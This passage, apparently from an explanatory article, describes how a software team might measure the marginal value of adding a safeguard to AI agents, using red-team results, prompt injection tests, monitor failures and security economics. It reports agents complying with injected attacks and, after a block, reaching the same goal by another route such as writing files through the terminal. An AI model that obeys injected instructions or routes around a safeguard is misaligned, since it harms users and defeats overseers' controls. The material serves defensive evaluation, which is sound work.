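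Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either. The table shows how much three other changes improved on the basic team.

| Change | Average gain in sepsis cases caught, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| The manager writes a safety document | 15 |
| One coder becomes safety lead, with authority to change any file | 26 |
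| Both | 32 |

The safety lead made it more likely that somebody tested the whole program and fixed what was wrong. The document did not increase testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. A company that adds one more reviewer may likewise gain little if nobody is responsible for testing the whole system.

The experiment measured divided responsibility, not false confidence. The agents mostly kept to their assigned tasks, and there is no evidence that they checked less because they trusted a safeguard. All of them ran on Claude models. Another Claude model labeled their behavior with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

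### When better controls have to wait

A guardrail can also do harm by making a more effective control seem less urgent. Suppose narrowing an agent's access would prevent $40,000 of losses a year, and a guardrail would prevent $8,000. If buying the guardrail leads the team to postpone the access work for six months, the delay costs $20,000, more than the guardrail prevents in two years.

The evidence that companies buy guardrails instead of fixing other security problems is only anecdotal. Schulhoff says that most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities he sees come from poor conventional security, such as running untrusted code without a sandbox or giving an agent too much access to data. This is consistent with guardrails displacing fixes, but the companies might have neglected these problems anyway. No published study seems to have compared how quickly companies with and without guardrails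 fix them.

### Giving safeguards credit for low risk

When little has gone wrong, people may credit their safeguards even if those safeguards had little to stop. The host of Lenny's Podcast quoted the technologist Alex Komoroske as saying that there had been no massive attack on AI agents because few people had adopted them, not because they were secure.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, raised a similar issue in October 2026 about a much larger danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had assessed whether models with harmful goals of their own could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It separately argued that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misbehavior.

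In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

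As capabilities grow, it matters whether risk is low because the safeguards work or because the model has limited abilities. Suppose a model makes one dangerous attempt a year, and its limited abilities give the attempt a 1% chance of success without safeguards. If the safeguards stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the yearly risk is 0.5%. Someone who credited only the safeguards would think they stop 99.5% of dangerous attempts. Now suppose a more capable successor would succeed half the time without safeguards. That person would expect a yearly risk of 0.25%, but the actual risk would be 25%, a hundred times as high.

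METR reviewed Anthropic's argument but did not test the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

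## How to measure the difference in a working system

The software team can use its own agent to estimate the terms in the marginal value formula. The team needs a test copy of the agent, records of past work, and a way to switch the candidate safeguard on and off. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Terms of V it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. List the harms that matter | H and L |
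| 2. Collect cases that the present stack misses | q |
| 3. Replay cases with and without the candidate | c, and a first estimate of f |
| 4. Run the candidate in shadow mode on live traffic, then briefly with blocking on | B, f and R, then k and part of S |
| 5. Attack the assembled system | c for adaptive attackers, and side effects on other safeguards (S) |
| 6. Retest after each model change | q, c and f again |

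### Listing harms and collecting misses

By listing the harms, the team decides what counts as a failure before it sees any results. Anthropic graded real coding sessions on a severity scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The team could put a dollar figure on each severity level to estimate L, and estimate H roughly from its own logs.

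The team can collect cases that its current safeguards miss from past incidents, mistakes that engineers reversed in time, attacks that succeeded in earlier tests, and recreations of public incidents. It should also keep a sample of the cases its safeguards stop. Without these, it cannot calculate q, the share of harmful attempts that get through, and it would not notice if the candidate safeguard made an existing one worse.

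Agents behave differently from run to run, so old results are a poor baseline. Suppose 45 cases got past the existing safeguards last month, but the same safeguards would stop ten of them on another try. If the team reruns the 45 only with the candidate safeguard added, it will wrongly credit the candidate with stopping those ten. The team should do new runs both with and without the candidate, along with an undefended control and a check on the grader's consistency.

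### Recording refusals and blocks separately

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because a safeguard blocks the action. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) records the two separately. It tests three agent programs with five models each, using three attacks and repeating each combination 20 times, for 900 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
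| The model began the attack, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The attacks failed 73% of the time, but the programs' own safeguards caused few of those failures. The model went through with the attack in 325 runs, and the programs blocked 82 of those, or about 25%. A team that credited the programs with every failed attack would estimate the programs' catch rate at 73%, almost three times the actual rate.

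A team can also make the opposite mistake and credit the model when a safeguard stopped the attack. In the OpenClaw program, one attack never succeeded against the model Kimi K2.7 Code, although the model went along with it in all 20 runs. In Claude Code, the same attack on the same model succeeded every time. A team that saw only the OpenClaw results might think the safeguard was unnecessary and remove it.

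The team should also follow each run to its end. Han found that after a block, the model often tried another route, such as writing a file through the terminal when the file-writing tool was blocked. A test that stopped at the first block would count some successful attacks as failures.

Even a careful record of outcomes does not show what each safeguard adds. The third program, Hermes, puts a warning in front of messages from other agents, telling the model to treat them as untrusted. In one combination, the attack failed in all 20 runs with the warning, and every run counted as a refusal by the model, so only removing the warning could reveal its effect. When Han replaced it with a neutral sentence, the attack succeeded in 12 runs. Han chose this combination because Hermes had done so much better on it than the other programs, so the warning probably matters less elsewhere.

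### Comparing the same cases

Suppose the team replays 400 harmful cases with and without the candidate. These are invented results:

| | Stopped with the candidate | Not stopped with the candidate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stopped by the present stack | 352 | 3 |
| Not stopped by the present stack | 15 | 30 |

The present stack misses 45 cases and the larger stack misses 33. If the team had tested each stack on a different set of 400 cases, the gap could easily be due to chance, because one set might have been harder. Because both stacks were tested on the same cases, the team can ignore the 382 with the same result and look at the 18 that changed.

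McNemar's test uses only the 18 cases where the two configurations gave different results. If the candidate made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either configuration, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur about 0.8% of the time. The observed split is therefore strong evidence that the candidate helps. The net gain is 12 cases in 400, or three percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about one to five points. Dividing the 12 by the 45 original misses gives a net conditional catch rate of 27%, which the team should use for c.

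The same method works for harmless tasks, where the team counts those that finish in only one configuration. In *The Price of Safety*, the defense that screened retrieved memories made four correct answers wrong and six wrong answers correct. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 75% of the time, so the ten changes are no evidence that the defense helped or hurt.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

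To find out what an existing safeguard contributes, the team can switch it off, leave the others on, and replay the same cases. Doing this for each safeguard in turn is called leave-one-out testing. With five safeguards, it takes six configurations, including the one with every safeguard on, while testing every possible combination would take 32.

The results can be misleading if the safeguards overlap. Suppose a filter stops 60 of 100 attacks and a judge stops 70, including 50 that the filter also stops, so together they stop 80. The table shows four ways to divide the credit between them.

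| Method | Filter | Judge | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add the filter first, then the judge | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Add the judge first, then the filter | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Leave one out | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of the two orders | 35 | 45 | 80 |

Leave-one-out gives neither safeguard credit for the 50 attacks that both stop. Each result is correct for removing that safeguard alone, but removing both would let through 80 more attacks, not the 30 that the two results add up to. A team should therefore remove one safeguard and test again before removing another.

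A safeguard's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the safeguards could be added. It is a reasonable way to share credit among the people who built them, but the wrong measure for deciding whether to add a new safeguard, because the new one is always added last. After adding it, the team should repeat the leave-one-out test on the older safeguards, because one of them may now add almost nothing.

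### When almost no attacks succeed

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. With permission checks off and no added safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%. If all three models faced the full 720 attempts, that average comes from two successes in 2,160. Even if auto mode had no effect, two successes would both fall in the same setup about half the time, so this difference is very little evidence that auto mode helps.

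The true success rate can also be above zero even when the score is perfect. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 720 attempts, the limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%. That is more than four times the 0.09% measured without auto mode, so the perfect score can't show that auto mode lowered the rate for any one model. Pooling the three models lowers the limit only to 0.14%.

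Ruling out a success rate of 0.09% would take about 3,300 attempts without a success. Showing a difference with McNemar's test would take more. Even if every changed case favored auto mode, the test would need at least six such cases to reach the usual 5% threshold. At a success rate of 0.09%, getting six successes without auto mode would take about 6,700 attempts on average, and the team would have to repeat all those attempts with auto mode on.

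The same 720 attempts were enough to measure a safeguard's effect where attacks often worked. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's coding agent, Codex, 19.03% of attacks (137) succeeded with full access and 5.83% (42) with an automated reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. Too few attacks succeeded against the Claude models without their safeguard for the test to measure its effect.

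All these calculations assume independent attempts, but ten runs of one scenario use the same attack and tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 4.2% instead of 0.4%. In general, m runs of each scenario are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent attempts, where n is the total number of runs and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If r is 0.3, the 720 attempts are worth about 195, and the limit is 1.5%. New scenarios therefore add more information than further repetitions. *The Price of Safety* ran every question three times but took the majority result and counted each question once, on the grounds that repeated runs reduce noise but "do not enlarge the sample."

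A team can avoid enormous tests by estimating q and c separately. It can estimate c roughly from a few dozen of the step 2 cases that get past the model and the present stack, without running thousands of attacks that the model refuses. It then multiplies c by H and q, which it estimates from other evidence, to account for how rare such cases are.

### Shadow mode and a short live trial

Harmless actions are so common that a team can soon get a good estimate of f from live traffic. Suppose the candidate runs in shadow mode for a week, during which the agent takes 20,000 actions. It flags 260 that the current stack allowed, and engineers find that 258 were harmless and two were harmful mistakes. The added false positive rate, f, is therefore about 1.3%. The team can use the same week's data to measure the volume of harmless actions (B) and the computing costs and delay that belong in R.

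Engineers have to review the blocked actions, because a count of blocks does not show how many were justified. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks," but the figure would be the same if every block had been a mistake.

Shadow mode can also count too many flags because the agent carries on after each one. If one task produces 30 flags for the same kind of command, a real block might have stopped the agent or changed its approach after the first. The team should therefore report the share of tasks with at least one flag as well as the share of actions flagged.

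A safeguard in shadow mode blocks nothing, so it can't show how much harm a false block does or how people respond to one. To measure these, the team can turn blocking on for a randomly chosen half of its tasks for a week or two. Comparing the two halves shows how many more tasks fail with blocking on, how much more time engineers spend on them, and how often engineers switch the safeguard off. This gives an estimate of k and of the part of S that comes from people's reactions.

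### Estimating incidents that nobody found

Engineers cannot calculate the candidate's catch rate from the two harmful mistakes in the shadow test, because they don't know how many others it missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would help little if harm is rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, engineers would have to read about 10,000 to find one.

Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two detectors search a year of logs for harm that got past the stack. Engineers confirm 40 true incidents from one and 30 from the other, with 24 on both lists. The first detector found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all incidents, the total is

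40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The detectors found 46 different incidents between them, out of an estimated total of 50, so about four remain undiscovered. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be as high as 55. This total is H·q, the number of harmful attempts a year that get past the existing defenses.

The method assumes that the detectors' misses are independent. If both tend to miss the same incidents, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. For example, there might be another 50 data thefts that neither detector can recognize. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 50 when the true total was 100.

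Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate the total number of actions an agent took, harmful or not, on a test system where the true number was known. Two activity logs lost records during the same outages. Estimates from those logs alone were too low by an average of 54 actions, out of roughly 316 to 353, and nothing in the output indicated the error. The 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

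Adding a record of what had changed by the end of the run, which did not depend on the logs, raised this to 269 of 277, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro set aside for technical problems count as failures. The software team should likewise choose sources that fail for different reasons. A model that reads the logs and a monthly comparison of the database with its backups would be better than two models reading the same logs.

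The team must also recognize when two reports describe the same incident. In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, cut the share of intervals that contained the true number from about 95% to 40%.

### Attacking the whole stack, then retesting it

To measure how the candidate performs against adaptive attackers, the team needs testers or an automated attacker to attack the complete system, once with the candidate and once without. Replayed cases and ordinary traffic can't show this. The attacker should have the same goals, knowledge and number of attempts both times, and should develop new attacks for each configuration. The net gain is the share of goals the attacker achieves only without the candidate, minus the share achieved only with it. Dividing the net gain by the total share achieved without the candidate gives c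 for campaigns.

Changing the model requires new tests, because it can change both what gets past the model and what the safeguards recognize. Changes to the surrounding software also require new tests. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reports 18 confirmed cases in which a safeguard was still running but the evidence it needed, or its verdict, did not reach the right place. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safeguards to AI models, a pattern detector correctly reported a match, but the software never passed the result to the part that blocks output. Eight of the cases involved a new kind of input or output that the existing safeguard did not cover.

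Liao looked for such cases among public software repairs, so the study does not show how common they are. It also compared only the faulty version with the repaired one, so it does not show that an update broke a safeguard that had worked before. Still, a simple test would have exposed these faults. Liao placed a harmless marker, which the safeguard should recognize, in the exact part of the system that had changed, and checked separately whether the safeguard detected it and whether the system acted on the result.

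The team could run the same kind of test after every update and again when the candidate leaves shadow mode. Blocking is switched off in shadow mode, so a week of excellent verdicts there is no evidence that blocking works. The team should also rerun a sample of its paired cases, because the marker test checks whether the safeguard is connected but not whether it still recognizes real attacks.

### Why incident counts before and after prove little

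Installing the candidate and comparing incident counts before and after is much easier, but it gives weak evidence of the safeguard's effect. Suppose the team had four incidents in the year before and one in the year after. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, five incidents would split at least that unevenly between two years about 38% of the time. Teams also tend to add safeguards after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The team may also have changed models or given its agents more work during that time. And the safeguard may uncover incidents that used to go unnoticed, so the count could rise even if harm falls.

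Comparisons between companies can also be misleading. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 studies of security measures, none of which was a randomized trial. They point out that financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best measures, because attackers target them more. Woods and Böhme's earlier review of cyber risk research, *SoK*, likewise found that simple statistics can make companies that spend more on security, or install more updates, look more likely to be compromised. The measures look better once researchers account for how exposed each company is and how much attackers target it.

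The bias can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for companies without it. A login check doesn't restore locked files, so Woods and Seymour suggest that these companies were better at security in general. Companies that install a guardrail for their agents may likewise be the ones that already restrict permissions and keep good backups.

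Insurance claims are a better source than news reports in one respect, because each claim involves a real loss. But once insurers find a risky product, they avoid customers who use it or require extra protection, as Seymour and Woods (2024) note in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to US insurance regulators. The link between the product and claims then weakens in later data, even if the product is as risky as before.

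Woods and Seymour still consider correlations useful when technical knowledge supports them. The team can apply this to its own incidents by checking whether the kinds that declined are the ones the safeguard could prevent. If it installs a rule against deleting databases and only deletions fall, the rule may well be the reason. If data leaks fall just as much, something else probably changed, because the rule doesn't prevent leaks.

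## Turning the estimates into a decision

Suppose the software team's company has grown, and its agents now take 5 million harmless actions a year. The team is considering another safeguard and has these estimates, all invented:

- The present stack lets through 20 harmful actions a year (H·q), at an average loss of $50,000 each (L).
- The candidate catches 90% of harmful actions alone, but only 30% of those that the stack misses (c).
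- It wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless actions that the stack would have allowed (f), at $5 each (k).
- It costs $60,000 a year to run (R), and the team sets side effects (S) at zero.

The marginal value is then

V = 20 × 0.30 × $50,000 − 5,000,000 × 0.002 × $5 − $60,000 = $190,000

Using the solo catch rate of 90% instead of the conditional rate of 30% would give a net benefit of $790,000 a year. Adding the candidate is worthwhile at either rate. But if attackers adapt and the conditional catch rate falls to 5%, the candidate prevents only $50,000 of losses a year and costs $110,000, so the company loses $60,000 a year.

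Setting V to zero gives the break-even conditional catch rate:

c* = (B·f·k + R + S) / (H·q·L) = $110,000 / $1,000,000 = 11%

The team only needs to know whether c is above 11%. If the candidate stopped 20 of 100 test cases that had gotten past the stack, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 29%, which is enough to decide. The assumption about side effects needs a similar check. If tired reviewers or wider permissions let through four more harmful actions a year, the extra $200,000 of losses would cancel the gain.

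### When only ranges are known

In practice the team will have ranges instead of single numbers. The table changes one estimate at a time and keeps the others at the values above.

| Estimate | Plausible range | V at the worst end | V at the best end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions missed a year | 10 to 40 | $40,000 | $490,000 |
| Average loss | $20,000 to $120,000 | $10,000 | $610,000 |
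| Conditional catch rate | 5% to 45% | −$60,000 | $340,000 |
| Cost of a false block | $1 to $20 | $40,000 | $230,000 |

Only the conditional catch rate can make V negative by itself, so the team should measure it first. The number of missed actions a year and the cost of each can make V negative together, as they do at 10 actions and $20,000 each, where V is −$50,000.

If the estimates vary independently, the team can find the expected value of V by putting their averages into the formula. This gives the wrong answer when the estimates are correlated. Suppose a quiet year has 10 attempts that get past the stack, of which the candidate stops half, and an equally likely year with determined attackers has 30, of which it stops a tenth. The averages are still 20 attempts and 30%, which multiply to six catches a year. The actual average is four, so the expected value of V is $90,000 rather than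 $190,000.

The team may also be unsure which of two scenarios will hold. If p is the probability that attackers adapt, the candidate's expected value is $190,000 − $250,000·p, which is positive as long as p is below 76%. At p = 50%, it is $65,000. A test that showed in advance whether the candidate would withstand adaptive attackers would let the team skip the purchase in the bad case. This would raise the expected value to $95,000, so the test is worth up to $30,000.

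Invoiced costs are the easiest to measure but may be the least important. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a set of 15 learned guardrails raised the average cost of running a coding agent from $0.158 to $0.162 per run, but the agent left some harmless work undone in 55 of 300 runs. If each of those runs cost $5 in lost work, the loss would average $0.92 per run, more than 200 times the increase in running costs.

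### Where to set the threshold

Many safeguards give each action a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A curve of the catch rate against the false positive rate at every threshold is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Vendors draw it for a product working alone, but the team needs one that counts only what the present stack lets through. For the candidate, four points on it might look like this:

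| Setting | Conditional catch rate | Added false positive rate | V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 20% | 0.05% | $127,500 |
| Standard | 30% | 0.2% | $190,000 |
| Strict | 36% | 0.5% | $175,000 |
| Very strict | 40% | 1% | $90,000 |

Moving from the standard setting to strict prevents another $60,000 of losses but adds $75,000 in costs from false blocks. Strict is the least valuable of the four settings, even though it catches the most.

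Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, developed this method for intrusion detectors, extending their work from 2001. If an operator responds to every alarm and ignores everything else, the expected cost per input, in units of the cost of one false alarm, is

(1 − b)·f + C·b·(1 − d)

Here b is the base rate, f the false positive rate, d the catch rate and C the number of false alarms that cost as much as one missed attack. The best setting is the one with the lowest expected cost. Ulvila and Gaffney applied this to a detector resembling one from a 1998 government test, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were attacks, and assumed that a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. The most sensitive of five settings was best, with a catch rate of 72% and an expected cost of about 0.009. The operator should ignore the alarms if the base rate is below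 about one in 15 million, and treat every session as an attack if it is above about one in 140.

They then added a second, equally good detector, and the expected cost fell to less than 0.003. They concluded that two detectors are better than one unless one is worthless, but they assumed independent mistakes and left out the cost of running the second. If the detectors' misses had the correlation of 0.43 that Yang found between model judges, the expected cost would be about 0.0057, and the second detector would save little more than half as much as it would if the misses were independent.

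A second detector can also help by confirming the first one's alarms. At very low base rates, Ulvila and Gaffney found it best to respond only when both detectors raise an alarm, which lets more attacks through but removes most false alarms. If false blocks are the team's main problem, a candidate that can overrule them may be worth more than one that adds blocks.

### Net benefit with and without the candidate

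Medical researchers face the same trade-off when a test leads to treatment that some patients don't need. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure that needs only the test results and a judgment about how the two kinds of error compare:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of cases. The threshold probability t is the risk at which a person would be indifferent between acting and not acting. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

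The team is indifferent between allowing and blocking an agent's action when the expected loss from allowing it equals the expected cost of blocking it, or t·L = (1 − t)·k, where t is the probability that the action is harmful. The odds t/(1 − t) are then k/L. With k = $5 per false block and L = $50,000 per loss, the odds are one to 10,000, so the team should block any action with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The ratio k/L varies a lot between agents. *ConfGuard* (2026), a safeguard for agents that schedule machine maintenance, assumes $50,000 for a missed failure and $200 plus downtime for a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.4% or higher.

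Suppose the company's agents attempt n = 200 harmful actions a year. The table shows net benefit multiplied by n, which is the number of harmful actions stopped per year minus a deduction for false blocks.

| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Net benefit at $5 per false block | Net benefit at $50 per false block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present stack | 180 | 15,000 | 178.5 | 165 |
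| With the candidate | 186 | 25,000 | 183.5 | 161 |

At $5 per false block, the candidate adds the equivalent of five stopped actions, worth $250,000. Subtracting its running cost, equivalent to 1.2 stopped actions, leaves 3.8, or the same $190,000 as before. At $50 per false block, the company would be better off without it. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of t, which helps when engineers disagree about what a false block costs. If one stack is better at every value any of them considers reasonable, they don't need to settle the disagreement.

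Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that the option with the highest expected benefit is generally the rational choice, even if its lead is not statistically significant. They compare this to choosing the bus route with the shorter average journey. A team could follow this advice for a safeguard that is cheap to install and remove, but should seek stronger evidence before signing a long contract.

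Blocking every action with a risk above t works only if the safeguard's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of actions with a score of 1% turn out to be harmful. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples will not be calibrated on real traffic. After the present stack has run, 20 harmful actions remain among about 5 million, or odds of one to 250,000. For an action to reach a true risk of 0.01%, or odds of about one to 10,000, the candidate safeguard's evidence must raise the odds of harm 25-fold. On the balanced training data, where the odds start at one to one, the same evidence would produce a score of about 96%. The right cutoff for a true risk of 0.01% could therefore be a displayed score of 96%, so the team should choose the cutoff by counting results on its own traffic.

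### The 37% rule

Security economists have looked for general limits on how much protection is worth buying. The best known comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models a company deciding how much to spend to reduce an expected loss. Each additional dollar reduces the expected loss, but by less than the one before. For the two forms of this relationship that Gordon and Loeb analyzed, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

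One of the two types shows where the number comes from. Suppose every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that the expected loss after spending z is E·e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is. The total cost, z + E·e^(−az), is lowest when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss. This gives

z/E = ln(aE) / (aE)

The right-hand side peaks at 1/e, when aE equals e. If protection is less effective than that, the company should spend a smaller share because it gets little in return. It can also spend a smaller share when protection is more effective, because a small amount of spending then provides a lot of protection.

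*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which applies the rule to controls on agents, goes too far in calling any program that spends more "over-insuring," because the limit depends on how risk responds to spending. According to *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Jan Willemson constructed responses that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but for which the best amount to spend is almost half the expected loss. Relaxing one of those conditions can raise the share to nearly 100%. For example, if the only effective control is all-or-nothing, costs $900,000, and eliminates a $1 million expected loss, buying it saves $100,000, although it costs 90% of the loss. Many safeguards come at a fixed price, so a smooth curve may describe them badly.

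The rule also can't show that a safeguard is worth buying. The present stack leaves an expected loss of $1 million, so the limit would be about $368,000. The candidate's total cost of $110,000 is well below that limit, whether the safeguard produces a net gain of $190,000 or a net loss of $60,000. At most, a team might use the rule as a reason to reconsider an unusually large budget.

Other models fill in some of what Gordon and Loeb left out. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best amount to spend on AI-specific defenses is zero when the system's capability and the potential loss are small enough that even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of damage. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes that the attacker's capability grows, and separates protective effort that loses value over time from structural prevention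 that lasts. A filter that needs retraining for every new kind of attack loses value in this way, while removing an agent's access to a database is closer to structural prevention. If the filter's catch rate is likely to decline, a one-year calculation of V would favor the filter too much.

### Detectors that work by deterring attackers

V is based on a fixed number of attempts, but a safeguard can also change how many people attack. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, modeled a company and hackers who respond to each other. They found that a detector has positive value only if its catch rate is high enough to deter hackers. That critical rate depends on what a hacker stands to gain and lose, and below it the company can be worse off than with no detector.

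Suppose an attacker gains $2,000 from a successful attack and loses $8,000 if caught. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below a critical level of 2,000 / (2,000 + 8,000), or 20%. Raising that chance by 10 percentage points would stop these attacks if it started at 15%, but would deter nobody if it started at 5%.

A detector could do harm by lowering an attacker's chance of being caught below the same threshold. Suppose a company's staff investigate a random 25% of users, which is enough to deter attackers. The company then buys a detector that flags 15% of attackers, and its staff start investigating only flagged users. An attacker's chance of being caught falls to 15%, and attacking becomes worthwhile again. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that a company can avoid this outcome, since a detector configured optimally for the company's attackers never has negative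 value. In the example, the staff could keep some of the random checks.

Their conclusion that a detector's value comes from deterrence doesn't apply to all threats against agents. An agent's accidental deletions can't be deterred, so a safeguard has to prevent them. Deterrence is also unlikely to work on someone who anonymously plants instructions on a web page, because that person loses almost nothing when an attempt is blocked. It is more likely to work on employees, or on customers whose accounts the company can close. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds that when existing defenses make attacking unprofitable, no further investment is worthwhile. It adds that responding better to break-ins can reduce harm even if break-ins remain as frequent.

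### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Aviation security offers a published example of valuing one layer of protection given the others. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors, and the US government greatly expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel on passenger flights. Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the two measures. They assumed that without new security measures, a similar attack would kill 3,000 people every ten years, an average of 300 a year.

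| | Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hardened doors | $40 million | 16.67% | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | 5 | $180 million |

US regulators usually accept costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors pass easily and the marshals fail. The shares of risk reduction are guesses. Stewart and Mueller credited half of the reduction to security before boarding and divided the rest equally among the doors, the marshals, and resistance by crew and passengers. They then cut the marshals' share by 90% because marshals are on only about one flight in ten. But the result doesn't depend on this division. The marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if they stopped every hijacking on the flights they covered and no other measure worked.

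Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, estimated that security before boarding, passengers, crew, armed officers other than air marshals, and hardened cockpit doors would together foil 93% of hijacking attempts. Air marshals would stop about 10% of the remaining 7%, adding only about 0.6 percentage points. A second barrier in front of the cockpit, for use when the door is open, would add about five points. If each attack caused a $50 billion loss, the barrier would pay for itself with one attack every 200 years, while the marshals would pay for themselves only with 2.4 attacks a year.

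Stewart and Mueller call these "otherwise successful" attacks, which is easy to misread. Their percentage points are shares of all attempts, so the break-even figures must count attempts that would succeed if there were no security at all. For attacks that would get past every other layer, the marshals' conditional catch rate of 10% applies. At $1.2 billion a year, the marshals would then break even at one such attack about every four years. In terms of V, this is the difference between H and H·q, and confusing the two can change a result by a factor of ten or more.

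The calculation also multiplies the layers' miss rates, which assumes that their failures are independent. If the other layers tend to miss the same attempts and together let through 20%, the marshals would add two percentage points instead of 0.6. They would still need more than one attack a year to pay for themselves. The conclusion holds because the marshals are so expensive, but overlap would matter far more in a comparison between two safeguards of similar cost.

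The most practical result is about moving money between layers. Stewart and Mueller considered a plan to add the barriers, double the budget for arming pilots and cut the marshals' budget by 75%. Without the cut to the marshals, the plan would cost another $900 million a year and foil only about 0.1% more attempts.

### Rare losses too large to absorb

Expected value is hardest to use when the main threat is a disaster that has never happened. Suppose the candidate safeguard would stop 5% of the attacks that could cost the company $1 billion, and count only that benefit. If the safeguard costs $110,000 a year, it breaks even when the chance of such a loss is 0.22% a year, or one in about 450 years. No company could check this from its own history, because it would need more than 1,300 years without a disaster to rule out a rate that high. TheSAFEGUARD would lose $100,000 a year if the true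 chance is 0.02% and gain $890,000 a year if it is 2%.

One good reason to leave a wide safety margin in such cases is that uncertainty itself raises the expected loss. If 0.02% and 2% are equally likely, the average is 1.01%, about five times the geometric mean of 0.2% that a person might choose as a compromise. The candidate's expected value is then about $395,000. This calculation doesn't assume any risk aversion.

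A firm may also be unable to survive the loss. Suppose a firm with $2 million has a 1% chance each year of losing $1.9 million. The expected loss is $19,000 a year, but if the firm values every doubling of its money equally, it should be willing to pay up to about $59,000 a year to remove the risk. Governments and very large companies can absorb most losses, so they have less reason to pay more than the expected loss. Bankruptcy limits how much a small firm can lose but not how much its customers can be harmed, so a firm that leaves that harm out of L will buy too little protection.

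Finally, a team can remove a safeguard that turns out to be useless, but it can't undo a catastrophe. Anthropic chose a broad safety margin for Fable 5 partly because of this kind of reasoning.

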